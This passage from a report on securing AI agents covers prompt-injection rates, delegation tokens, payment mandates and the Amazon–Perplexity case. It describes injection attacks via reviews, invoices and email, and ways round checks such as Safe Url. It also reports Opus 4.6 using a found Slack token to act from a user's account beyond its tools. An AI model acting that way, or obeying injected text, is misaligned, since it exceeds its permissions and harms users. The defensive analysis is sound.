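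Later results give even less reason to think that the interface explains the difference. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's figures, reports that single attack attempts on the screen succeeded only 0.43% of the time against the later Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 5's rate in its screen test was about 0.5%. Attack success rates in coding tests, meanwhile, were no longer zero. Digital Applied (2026) reports a rate of 0.41% for Claude Fable 5, with 200 attempts per scenario, and Opus 4.8 did worse. Both models are newer than Opus 4.6, so the coding attacks had probably become stronger.

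The success rate of attacks in browser tests depends heavily on the attacker. In the February system card, attackers with ten attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 2.06% of 389 browser scenarios. In a later browser test, the figure for the same model was 80.41%. Both tests used web pages and both figures exclude additional safeguards, so neither the type of interface nor the safeguards can explain the difference.

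To isolate the interface's effect, researchers would have to give one model the same task and the same injected text twice, once through typed functions and once through the screen. They would also have to let the attacker adapt equally to both. The shop would be suitable for this test, with the injected text placed in a product review.

The evidence for a difference between interfaces is better when nobody is attacking the agent. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking, both when coding and when using a graphical interface. Changing its instructions reduced this behavior in coding but not in the graphical interface. The finding covers only one model, but it suggests that caution doesn't automatically carry over from one interface to another.

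### When the agent goes back to clicking

A structured interface limits an agent only if the agent has no other way to act. The shop's `add_to_cart` function accepts at most ten items and can't complete a purchase. But WebMCP adds functions to a page that still has all its buttons. Despite the function's limits, a prompt injection in a review could lead an agent that can also click to open the cart, change the quantity to 100 and press "Buy now".

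This situation is likely because agents get the most done when they can fall back to the page. Steiner and colleagues recommend structured access where it exists and browsing as a fallback. In *MCPWorld*, the agent's success rate would have been about 22 percentage points lower without the screen. A company that wants the full protection of a structured interface has to accept a lower success rate until the tools cover nearly everything its agent needs.

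Agents that lack a tool may also find a workaround that nobody offered them. During Anthropic's internal testing, Opus 4.6 needed to search the company's knowledge base but had no tool for it. It found a Slack access token on the computer and used the command line to send a question from the user's account to a Slack bot that could search the knowledge base. It could do this because staff had deliberately given it broad permissions.

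The limit therefore has to be somewhere that every route passes through. If the shop's server refused orders above ten items, the rule would apply to both clicks and function calls, but it would also apply to human customers. A wrapper could instead block the agent's clicks on that site and let it use only the registered functions.

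## What would agent identity, delegated payment and undo add?

A wrapper can stop the company's own agent from making a bad payment, but the bank and the suppliers still can't tell whether a request comes from a person or an agent, whom the agent works for, or how much it may spend. To find out, they need systems that they and the company both use.

Chan and colleagues sort such systems by three functions. Attribution links an action to a particular agent and to the person or company behind it. Interaction covers the rules and channels agents use to deal with others. Response means detecting harm and undoing it.

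A separate channel for agents is an example of the second function. A bank could close it during an attack without locking out its human customers. Chan and colleagues are thinking of attacks by worms, malicious instructions that spread from one agent to the next. Services could attract agents to the channel by letting them make more requests there than on the ordinary website. But agents that cope well with ordinary websites have less reason to switch, so Chan and colleagues think it may be important to start work on the channel early.

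### What is wrong with lending an agent a password?

The quickest way to give an agent access to a service is to hand it a person's password or a long-lived key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% have them use shared keys.

If the invoice agent logs in with an employee's password, the bank's records will show that she made every payment. NIST's *Back to the Future* warns that this destroys accountability, which matters most in areas such as finance and health. The agent can also do anything she can do at the bank, and the company can't cut it off without changing her password.

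South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that buys a flight. The user could put her card details in the prompt and tell the agent to stay within a budget, but then her money would be safe only if the agent obeyed. They recommend that the booking service store the card and enforce the spending limit itself.

### Signed web requests

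Websites mostly identify automated visitors by the name a program gives for itself, which anyone can copy, or by its internet address, which may belong to a cloud company with many customers. Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard, replaces these with signatures. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The agent's operator creates a pair of keys. It publishes the public key at a web address and keeps the private key secret.
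2. The agent signs each request with the private key. The signature covers at least the website's domain and an expiry time.
3. The request normally includes the address of the public key. The website fetches the key and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves only that the sender holds a key from that address. It doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is honest or whether anybody authorised the request. The draft also forbids keys tied to an individual. A bank could therefore learn that a request came from OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, but not which user it was working for.

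The minimum signature would be too weak for payments because it doesn't have to cover the contents of the request. Somebody who obtained one signed request could reuse the signature on a different request to the same website until the signature expired. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of no more than 24 hours and advise agents to sign more of the request. They define no way to revoke a stolen key. The operator can remove the key from the published list, but each website will accept it until the website next refreshes its copy of the list.

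Some agents already sign their requests. Cloudflare Radar's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* gives the address where that agent publishes its keys. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists ChatGPT agent among the first four members of a "signed agents" category, with Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Anyone can publish a key, but Cloudflare decides which agents belong in the category. Cloudflare filters automated traffic for many websites, so its decisions could affect which agents can use much of the web.

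Certificates would create a similar dependence. A certifier might vouch, for example, that a person regularly reviews an agent's actions. Chan and colleagues warn that certifiers can be incompetent or too close to the companies they certify. TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often made no checks. Edelman found in 2009 that websites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without one.

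Identification also threatens people who have good reasons to be anonymous, such as whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and reveal it only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Signing is voluntary under Web Bot Auth, and Meunier and Major write that websites can infer nothing about a sender from a missing signature. But they may still turn away unsigned visitors, so signing could become compulsory in practice.

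### Tokens that name the user and the task

To know whom an agent acts for, the bank needs a credential that the customer has approved. South and colleagues propose a delegation token, a signed record of the user, the agent, its permissions and their expiry. A simplified token for the invoice agent might contain:

```
{
  "user": "finance@company.example",
  "agent": "invoice-agent-17",
  "task": "pay supplier invoices",
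  "max_payment_usd": 5000,
  "expires": "2026-12-04T18:00:00Z"
}
```

The bank checks the signature and refuses any payment above the limit. Its records now distinguish the agent from the employee, and the company can cancel the token without affecting her login. South and colleagues extend OAuth, which MCP also uses, and OpenID Connect, a related login standard, so services could build on systems they already have.

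A token can also describe what the agent can't do. In one of their examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The agent can read only text, so it produces a diagnosis without watching a specialist's video assessment. The doctor overlooks the agent's standard warning that it didn't use all the information. If the agent had logged in with a token that described this limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

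Delegation becomes harder when an agent passes part of its work to another agent. The usual rule is that each step may remove permissions from those the employee granted, but never add any. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed standard, requires services to check the entire chain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes tokens that enforce the rule cryptographically. The cryptography doesn't help if the initial permissions are too broad, and in some systems a language model chooses the permissions.

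Cancelling permissions in a chain is also complicated. Suppose the purchasing and finance departments both use an agent that reads scanned documents. If purchasing withdraws its permission, the agent should keep working for finance. VERA, one of the systems in the survey, maintains an agent's access as long as at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. Otsuka and colleagues find no standard in use for verifying chains of several steps, although OAuth works well for a single step.

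A thief who copies an ordinary token can use it until it expires. NIST recommends short-lived tokens, and tokens that work only with a secret key held by the agent. Neither measure helps if an attacker controls the agent through a prompt injection, because the agent then presents its own genuine token. According to Enterprise Security Tech, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warns that a compromised agent could approve payments while appearing legitimate in the audit logs. Otsuka and colleagues make the more general point that verifying what an agent is doesn't guarantee what it will do. Knowing who is responsible may deter misuse and help the victim recover money, but only the limits in the token can stop the payment.

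### Paying an invoice with Google's protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) builds such limits into the payment. Google launched it in September 2025 with support from more than 60 organisations, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal, according to Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* covers purchases the user approves on the spot and purchases an agent makes later, within limits the user has signed.

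Google designed the protocol for online shops. If a supplier's billing system supported it, an agent could pay an invoice in the employee's absence like this:

1. The agent drafts two "open mandates", which set out what it may do. The checkout mandate names the supplier and the goods. The payment mandate sets a limit of, say, $2,000. Both include the agent's public key and should have an early expiry time.
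2. A trusted screen shows the mandates to the employee. This screen must run on ordinary code, without a language model. She confirms with her fingerprint, and the screen signs the mandates.
3. The supplier's system sends the agent a signed bill for $1,850.
4. The agent writes two "closed mandates" for this exact bill and signs them with its own key. They contain a hash of the bill, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the bill.
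5. The company's bank checks the signatures and compares the payment with the employee's limits. If everything matches, it issues a payment token.
6. The supplier checks that the bill is the one it signed and that the order fits the checkout mandate. The supplier's payment processor checks that the token is for this bill.
7. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

The forger's task is now much harder. He can't sign a bill as the supplier, and his hidden note can't raise a limit the employee has already signed. A stolen mandate is useless without the agent's private key.

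The merchant checks the list of permitted merchants, so a forger who had registered as a merchant could skip that check. The payment mandate, which the bank checks, should therefore name the payee as well. AP2 lets developers add constraints like this.

The other gap is that an agent could pay twice. The protocol forbids the agent from reusing its mandates unless the first purchase attempt failed, but a hijacked agent could ignore this rule. The bank therefore needs its own record of the mandates it has already accepted.

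If the bank closes both gaps, the company can calculate the most it could overpay. If it actually owes supplier *i* an amount *b*ᵢ and the employee signs a limit of *L*ᵢ, that maximum is Σ(*L*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ), or $1,350 for nine bills of $1,850 with limits of $2,000 each. As with the supplier list, a dishonest supplier could still pad a bill, but by no more than $150.

The employee has to know roughly what each bill should be, and if she sets high limits to save time, the protection shrinks. She would also have to sign a separate mandate for each of the nine bills, because AP2's rules for listing items don't yet let one mandate cover several purchases.

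AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* presents the signed mandates and receipts as evidence for disputes. They can show that the employee approved a limit of $2,000 and that the agent, not the supplier, chose the wrong item. The protocol leaves the payment networks to decide who bears the loss.

AP2 has several rivals. OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol gives a merchant a payment token that is valid only for that merchant, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on Web Bot Auth to help merchants recognise approved agents, and Mastercard's Agent Pay replaces card numbers with tokens for agents. Coinbase's x402 lets software pay for web services in digital currency, and AP2 can use it as a payment method.

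Little public evidence shows how much people use any of these. Starting in September 2025, ChatGPT users in the United States could buy from Etsy sellers through OpenAI and Stripe's protocol. In July, Lumar (2026), which sells website-analysis software, rated AP2 as in "early pilots". It found long lists of partners but no verified use by an outside company in a live service.

### Which actions can anyone undo?

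When prevention fails, the company may still be able to reverse the damage. How far it can do so depends on the action.

| Action | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|
| Changing or deleting a file | Yes, if an earlier copy survives |
| Booking a hotel | Usually, within the cancellation period |
| Paying by card | Often, through a refund or a dispute |
| Paying in digital currency | Usually only if the recipient agrees |
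| Sending an email | Only if the service holds it back for a while |
| Revealing a password | No, but the owner can change the password |
| Revealing somebody's salary | No |
| Causing a physical injury | No |

A company can restore its own files without anyone's help, and Chan and colleagues consider rollbacks useful even if few others adopt them. But to recall a payment, the company needs the bank's cooperation, and the forger may already have moved the money.

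A delay can make an action reversible for a while. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before it deletes a storage volume. The invoice agent's bank could similarly hold Friday's payments until Monday, which would give the employee time to look at the whole batch and notice that one supplier's account number had changed. The delay doesn't help if nobody looks, and it is unsuitable for payments due the same day. It wouldn't prevent leaks either, unless the software also held back outgoing messages.

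Agents can use undo during a task as well. STRATUS, a 2025 system by researchers at the University of Illinois, IBM and other institutions, repairs faults in cloud software. If an attempted repair makes the software worse, the system reverses it and tries something else. On two benchmarks, its success rate was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. The method needs a reliable way to reverse every change, which is easier for a company's own servers than for dealings with strangers.

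Rollbacks could also make strangers more willing to trade. Chan and colleagues suggest that two users could let their agents make a deal that becomes void if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other.

Merchants may resist easy reversal, because they can't plan their stock if customers' agents keep reversing orders. Governments have overruled such objections before, for example with the US law that lets consumers dispute fraudulent card payments. Easy reversal may also make developers and users careless, since somebody else pays for their mistakes. Chan and colleagues suggest treating reversal like insurance, charging users premiums and a share of each loss.

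### How far has the work on standards got?

Experts disagree somewhat about how urgent agent identity is. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, whose top ten priorities do not list it as a separate item. Their item on permission frameworks does include auditing what agents do, which would be difficult without identifying them. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that sells oversight tools for agents, but the experts determined the ranking. At an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026, researchers' priorities explicitly included ways to identify and authenticate agents so that others can trace what they do.

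NIST's work on agent identity is still at an early stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Its questions include how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to link an agent's actions to a person's approval. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

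NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the comments and an online collection of resources. Its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes the project as potential and asks for more comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.) If the project goes ahead, NIST plans to build example systems from commercial products and publish a practical guide.

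The first phase would cover agents inside companies, where one organisation controls both the agent and many of the systems it uses, but not agents from untrusted outside sources. NIST acknowledges that outside agents are a harder problem. When a customer's agent contacts a bank or shop, the business has little control over the agent's identity and may not be able to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards and took over AP2 in April 2026, is working on credentials that link an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is at an early stage.

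## What decides whether a safer environment gets adopted?

Many parts of a safer environment now exist, at least as drafts, but few services have adopted them. One common obstacle is that the organisation that pays for a change may not be the one that benefits. Another is that some changes bring little benefit until many organisations have made them.

### Who pays and who benefits

A lab can harden a model once, and every customer gets the improvement with the next release. OpenAI's training against GPT-Red took a lot of computing power, but the company can spread the cost over all its users, and a model that resists attacks is easier to sell.

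A bank can build a supplier-only login for agents without needing other banks to do the same. But it has less incentive to build one, because it pays for the work while its customers get most of the protection.

Whether a bank gains from supporting signed payment mandates also depends on how many of its customers have agents that can use them. If support costs the bank *c* a year, and it gains *v* a year from each of the share *s* of its *M* business customers with such agents, it comes out ahead only if *sMv* > *c*, or *s* > *c*/(*Mv*). With a cost of $500,000, 20,000 customers and a gain of $50 each, half the customers would need suitable agents for the bank to break even. But developers have little reason to build those agents until banks accept mandates, so banks and developers each wait for the other to act first.

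| Measure | Who pays | Who benefits | Useful with one adopter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened model | Laboratory | All its customers | Yes |
| Wrapper | Company using the agent | The same company | Yes |
| Supplier-only login | Bank | Mostly the bank's customers | Yes |
| Signed payment mandates | Banks, suppliers and agent developers | All of them, and their customers | No |

A wrapper avoids both obstacles. The company that installs it prevents its own losses from the first day, whatever the bank does. Chan and colleagues suggest that organisations with few resources could concentrate on measures that don't need wide adoption. Wrappers such as Progent work with existing agents, so installation is not a large obstacle either. However, the wrapper blocks some legitimate tasks, and it protects only the company that installs it, so the forger can send his invoice to another company.

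If this account is right, changes that one party can make alone should spread more easily than changes that require many parties to act at once. Four older cases mostly support this prediction, but they also show that a widely adopted change can do little to improve safety.

### Parameterised queries

Programmers had parameterised queries, the remedy for SQL injection, before most of them knew about the problem. Java's standard database interface included parameterised queries in 1997, and Jeff Forristal published an early description of SQL injection in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in December 1998.

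A programmer can adopt parameterised queries one at a time, without anyone else's cooperation, and each converted query is safe from then on. Yet in 2025 MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues software flaws, still ranked SQL injection second on its annual list of the most dangerous software weaknesses. In 2023, criminals used an SQL injection flaw in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,700 organisations, affecting over 90 million people.

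Old unsafe queries persist because they work. Someone has to find each one, rewrite it and test the result, all for a change that customers don't notice. Programmers also keep writing new unsafe queries, since most databases still accept them. An attacker needs only one, so a company that has converted 99% of a program's queries can still lose the whole database.

Narisetty and colleagues conclude from such cases that "detection lost and structure won". Language models have no parameterised queries, so the nearest equivalent for agents is a typed tool such as `pay_invoice`. The tool protects only the actions taken through it, just as parameterising one query leaves the others open to injection. An agent that can also log in to the bank's website can bypass the tool.

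### Content Security Policy

In a cross-site scripting attack, someone gets a website to include their code in a page, for example through a comment, and other visitors' browsers run it. Content Security Policy (CSP) limits the damage by letting the website send the browser rules about which scripts may run. The browser blocks all other scripts.

A few browser makers had to support Content Security Policy (CSP) first, but then any website could adopt it alone, and many did. In *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues at Google found CSP on about 1.7 million hosts (roughly, separate website addresses). On 99.34% of those hosts, the policy gave no benefit against cross-site scripting.

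Compatibility was a large part of the problem. By default, CSP blocks scripts written directly into a page, and websites had years of them. Moving them out of the pages was tedious, so many developers added the setting `unsafe-inline`, which allows such scripts, including an attacker's. Others listed the outside domains from which scripts could load. Of the 15 domains developers listed most often, 14 hosted something an attacker could use to get around the policy.

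Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended giving each approved script a random code that changes every time the page loads. Attackers can't predict the code, so the browser blocks their scripts. Developers no longer have to judge whether a whole domain is safe, but they have to change their pages.

The same could happen with MCP. The number of servers that use OAuth is a poor measure of safety if their tokens allow nearly everything, just as the number of websites with CSP was a poor measure of protection against cross-site scripting. A weak policy may also do more harm for agents, because CSP is a backup for websites that should already be sanitizing user input, whereas an agent's permissions may be the only firm limit on what it can do. Narrow permissions are also harder to write, because an agent's tasks are less predictable than the scripts on a page.

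### Memory-safe code in Android

Much of Android, Google's phone operating system, is written in C and C++. In these languages, a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite memory they shouldn't reach. Languages such as Rust and Java rule out most of these mistakes. Rewriting Android would have taken an enormous effort, so Google mostly left the old code alone and wrote new code in the safer languages.

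*Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (Vander Stoep and Rebert, Google, 2024) reports that memory flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google later reported that the share fell below 20% in 2025.

This worked because vulnerabilities are concentrated in new code. People gradually find and fix the flaws in old code. Vander Stoep and Rebert estimate that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. If the decline is exponential, the number per line halves about every 1.7 to 2.8 years. Once programmers stop adding unsafe code, the remaining flaws become rarer even if nobody rewrites the old code.

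It helped that Rust code can work alongside C++ in the same program. Central control also helped, because Google could set the direction for its own programmers, pay for the tools they needed and benefit from fewer emergency repairs.

A company could follow the same policy with agents by giving every new service narrow permissions and leaving the old ones until later. But the old services wouldn't become safer with age, as C++ code does when people find and fix its flaws. A bank login that gives full power over an account is working as designed, so there is no flaw to fix. The old services would need new permissions or a wrapper, unless AI makes it cheap to rewrite them.

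### The automated highway

In 1991, the US Congress asked for a working prototype of an automated highway by 1997. A consortium that included General Motors, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley demonstrated one in August 1997 on 7.6 miles of Interstate 15 near San Diego. Engineers had set magnets in the road surface, and eight Buicks followed them in a line, about 6.5 metres apart, without anyone steering.

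The demonstration worked, but the federal government soon withdrew its support. The United States has about four million miles of public roads. A driver would gain nothing from a car that follows magnets until many roads had magnets, and a state would gain little from installing them until many drivers had such cars. The bank faces the same problem with payment mandates, on a much smaller scale. At the same event, Carnegie Mellon showed vehicles that used cameras and other sensors and needed no magnets.

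Waymo took that second route with its driverless cars. They use maps and sensors to drive on existing streets, so the company could start in one city without asking anyone to rebuild the roads. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. In Waymo's analysis of over 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

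Roadworks on freeways have been much harder for robotaxis. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025 (Roads & Bridges, *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*). In May 2026 a passenger posted that his car had driven through cones and sped away from the police (SFist, 2026), and Waymo paused its freeway rides. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, the software could fail to recognise a construction zone, or enter one because it prioritised avoiding other hazards.

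California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November after the problem returned. Several cars had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets.

Hardening the agent can come first and create demand for a better environment. Cones and parked patrol cars mark road closures for human drivers. A digital notice of each closure would be easier for a driverless car to interpret, and US transport agencies already have a common format for such notices, the Work Zone Data Exchange. Driverless cars are already in use, so a road agency that publishes closures helps many passengers at once, whereas burying magnets in the road to guide cars in 1997 did not.

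California could also order one company off one kind of road, but no regulator has similar control over which AI agents may log in to banks. Agents on the internet also face people who try to deceive them, whereas construction crews don't arrange cones to deceive cars. An average over millions of ordinary miles is a good measure of a car's safety. A similar average is a worse measure for agents, because a forger can look for one fake invoice that works and send it to everybody.

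### Websites that lose money when agents visit

So far, services have had too little reason to adopt a safer interface. Some have a reason to refuse one, because they earn money from human attention. Amazon, for example, earned about $56 billion in advertising revenue in 2024, and SiliconANGLE (2025) points out that targeted advertising stops working when no person sees the products.

Suppose a shop earns $0.40 in advertising from each human visit. One visit in ten leads to a sale with a profit of $2, which adds an average of $0.20, for a total of $0.60 per visit. Agents earn the shop nothing from advertising, so three in ten of their visits would have to end in a sale to bring in as much. Agents sent to buy a particular item might easily reach that rate, but agents that compare prices at ten shops and buy from the cheapest would not.

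### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet. Its assistant can shop on Amazon from the user's own account.

*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyers, dates the dispute to November 2024, before Comet existed, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a small number of accounts it managed. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon detected Comet's assistant in its store, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, according to the letter, Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Amazon sued in November 2025.

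Amazon's arguments concern security, consent and service quality. On security, Amazon's letter cites outside researchers who found that prompt injection and phishing worked against Comet. Amazon adds that Perplexity's terms let the company collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. On consent, Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. On service quality, it complains that Comet may not choose the best price or delivery option, and that customers using Comet can't add a product to a delivery already on its way.

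Perplexity replied that credentials stay on the user's device and never reach its servers. In a blog post quoted by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it argued that Amazon "should love this" because easier shopping means more sales, but that Amazon cares more about showing ads. According to Customer Experience Dive, Perplexity also claimed that Amazon was denying people the right to hire an assistant.

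Amazon's security argument can be sound even though the company also has a commercial motive. An agent that attackers can redirect is dangerous in a logged-in shopping account, wherever the password is stored. But Amazon also has its own shopping chatbot and has tested "Buy For Me", a feature that buys from other companies' websites, according to PPC Land's *Amazon demands Perplexity stop AI shopping in Comet browser dispute*. If security were its only concern, Amazon could offer outside agents a login with a spending limit. Its chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was talking to possible partners.

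### What the courts have decided so far

In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon accounts. The order never took effect because it was suspended during the appeal. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned it.

The main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against hacking, which punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains how the ruling depended on the way Comet works:

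1. The browser on the user's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions, such as what to click.
4. The browser on the user's computer carries them out.

On this description, Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court held that the assistant is a tool and that the user accesses Amazon through it. It rejected the claim under California's computer crime law for the same reason. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges also worried Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals for using an agent.

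The ruling is narrow. The court wrote that it did "not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and it left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways. In a footnote it added that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter because the August ruling rested on the facts then before the court.

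Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant. Users who sent Muse to shop there saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent had violated terms they had accepted. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords without seeing them, and had refused to remove Amazon from Muse. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

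For now, the ruling favours agents that run in the user's own browser and use pages made for people. A company whose servers contact the shop directly might not get the same protection. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, expects courts to look closely at what each provider does. He says the provider could become the legally responsible party at some undefined point.

The dispute also gives developers a reason not to identify their agents, because a website can refuse only the agents it recognises. Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, which would help it investigate fraud and treat agents differently from people. In August 2025 Amazon used a file to tell automated visitors from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to stay away, but the file works only if visitors read and obey it. A developer who signs every request under Web Bot Auth makes such refusals easier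 to enforce. More developers would probably sign if websites offered them something for it, such as guaranteed access on published terms, though the websites might want a fee.

### What could force adoption?

Earlier changes to payment systems and the web often needed pressure from someone with power over many participants. In the example of the bank and the payment mandates, pressure can work by raising either the bank's gain *v* from each customer or the share *s* of customers who are ready.

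Liability raises the gain from adopting a safer environment. In October 2015, card networks in the United States changed who pays when criminals use a counterfeit card. If the card had a chip but the shop couldn't read it, the shop usually bore the loss instead of the card's issuer. Visa reported that the number of shops accepting chip cards rose from 392,000 in September 2015 to 3.7 million in March 2019. At shops that had upgraded, losses from counterfeit cards fell by 87%. The rule worked well because it put the loss on whichever side had failed to upgrade.

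Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse many consumers, charities and very small businesses tricked into sending a payment, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving institutions each pay half. This gives banks a reason to offer something like the supplier-only login, although regulators wrote the rule with deceived people in mind, and it is unclear how it would apply to a deceived agent.

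The EU's new product liability rules cover software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. A person harmed by a defective product won't have to prove its maker was negligent. Only individuals can claim compensation under the rules, not companies, so PocketOS couldn't have used them to recover its losses from the deleted database.

Insurers can demand safeguards before they sell a policy. Many cyber insurers now ask whether a company uses multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a customer's policy, alleging that the customer had overstated how widely it used multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company now similarly links insurance for agents to an audit against its own standard. But insurers can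 more easily exclude harm from generative AI from general liability policies altogether, using standard clauses available since January 2026.

Large buyers can write safeguards into their contracts. Since November 2025, the US Defense Department has been phasing in a rule that suppliers must show they meet its security standard before they win certain contracts. For many suppliers who handle sensitive information, the standard contains 110 requirements, including least privilege. A supplier that gives an agent access to everything would have trouble meeting that requirement, even though it wasn't written for agents.

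A dominant platform can get almost everyone to adopt a safer environment by changing a default. HTTPS encrypts the traffic between a browser and a website. In July 2018, Google's Chrome began to mark every page without it as "Not secure". Google reports that the share of pages Chrome users loaded over HTTPS rose from 30–45% in 2015 to 95–99% around 2020. The warning doesn't explain all of that rise, because much of it came earlier and website owners could by then get the necessary certificates free. But it gave owners who had ignored HTTPS a reason to adopt it, since visitors could now see that their sites lacked protection.

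Chan and colleagues use Chrome's warnings as a model for agents, with certified safeguards in place of encryption. The companies behind the most popular agents could also use such warnings for services. Claude or ChatGPT, for example, could warn users about any MCP server that lacks authorisation, or refuse to connect to it. This would influence developers more than an optional rule in the specification, because those who left out authorisation would lose users. But it would also let a few companies decide which services agents can reach, and Amazon's treatment of Muse shows how a company can use such power against a competitor.

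## How do the two strategies combine in deployed products?

Companies that sell agents can't wait for banks and websites to build safer interfaces. They harden the model, put controls around it and ask the user about whatever those measures don't cover. ChatGPT, Claude Code and the agent in Google's Chrome browser all do this, but their firmest limits differ. ChatGPT checks data before it leaves, Claude Code confines commands, and Chrome restricts which websites the agent can use.

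### ChatGPT: checking what leaves the conversation

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) treats prompt injection as a kind of social engineering, like the tricks fraudsters use on people. It reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. The email looks like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It contains a request for an employee's name and address and a claim that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to submit them to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for research into the day's emails.

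A classifier has trouble with such an email because little in it looks like an attack. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It models a better defence on how an employer manages a customer service worker who can give refunds. The employer gives her rules but expects some customers to fool her, so the software also limits how much she can refund.

Training is ChatGPT's first defence, and for the Atlas browser it includes the retraining loop. Most attacks that OpenAI sees try to get secret information out of a conversation, and most fail because the model refuses. The next defence, Safe Url, is for cases where the model doesn't refuse. It addresses the kind of leak that EchoLeak demonstrated, in which Copilot put confidential data into a web address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains the check:

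1. A crawler records public web addresses, much as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations.
2. When the agent tries to open an address, software looks for that exact address in the crawler's records.
3. If the address is there, the agent can open it. The address existed independently of the conversation, so it probably doesn't contain the user's data.
4. If the address isn't there, the agent has to try something else, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

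A list of trusted websites would be simpler but weaker, because a trusted site may redirect the agent to an attacker's site. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that users would learn to click through them.

Safe Url protects only against leaks through web addresses, and it might not stop all of them. In principle, an attacker could publish one page for each letter of the alphabet, wait for the crawler to record the pages, and get the agent to open them in an order that spells a password. Safe Url also wouldn't stop the agent from paying a forger or giving a misleading summary.

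ChatGPT also has a much stricter setting called Lockdown Mode. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it limits browsing to stored copies of pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off Agent Mode and live connections to other services, though companies can allow particular apps. OpenAI says most users don't need it. Someone who turns it on for a personal account gets firm protection against many leaks but can't use Agent Mode.

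### Claude Code: a sandbox and an automatic reviewer

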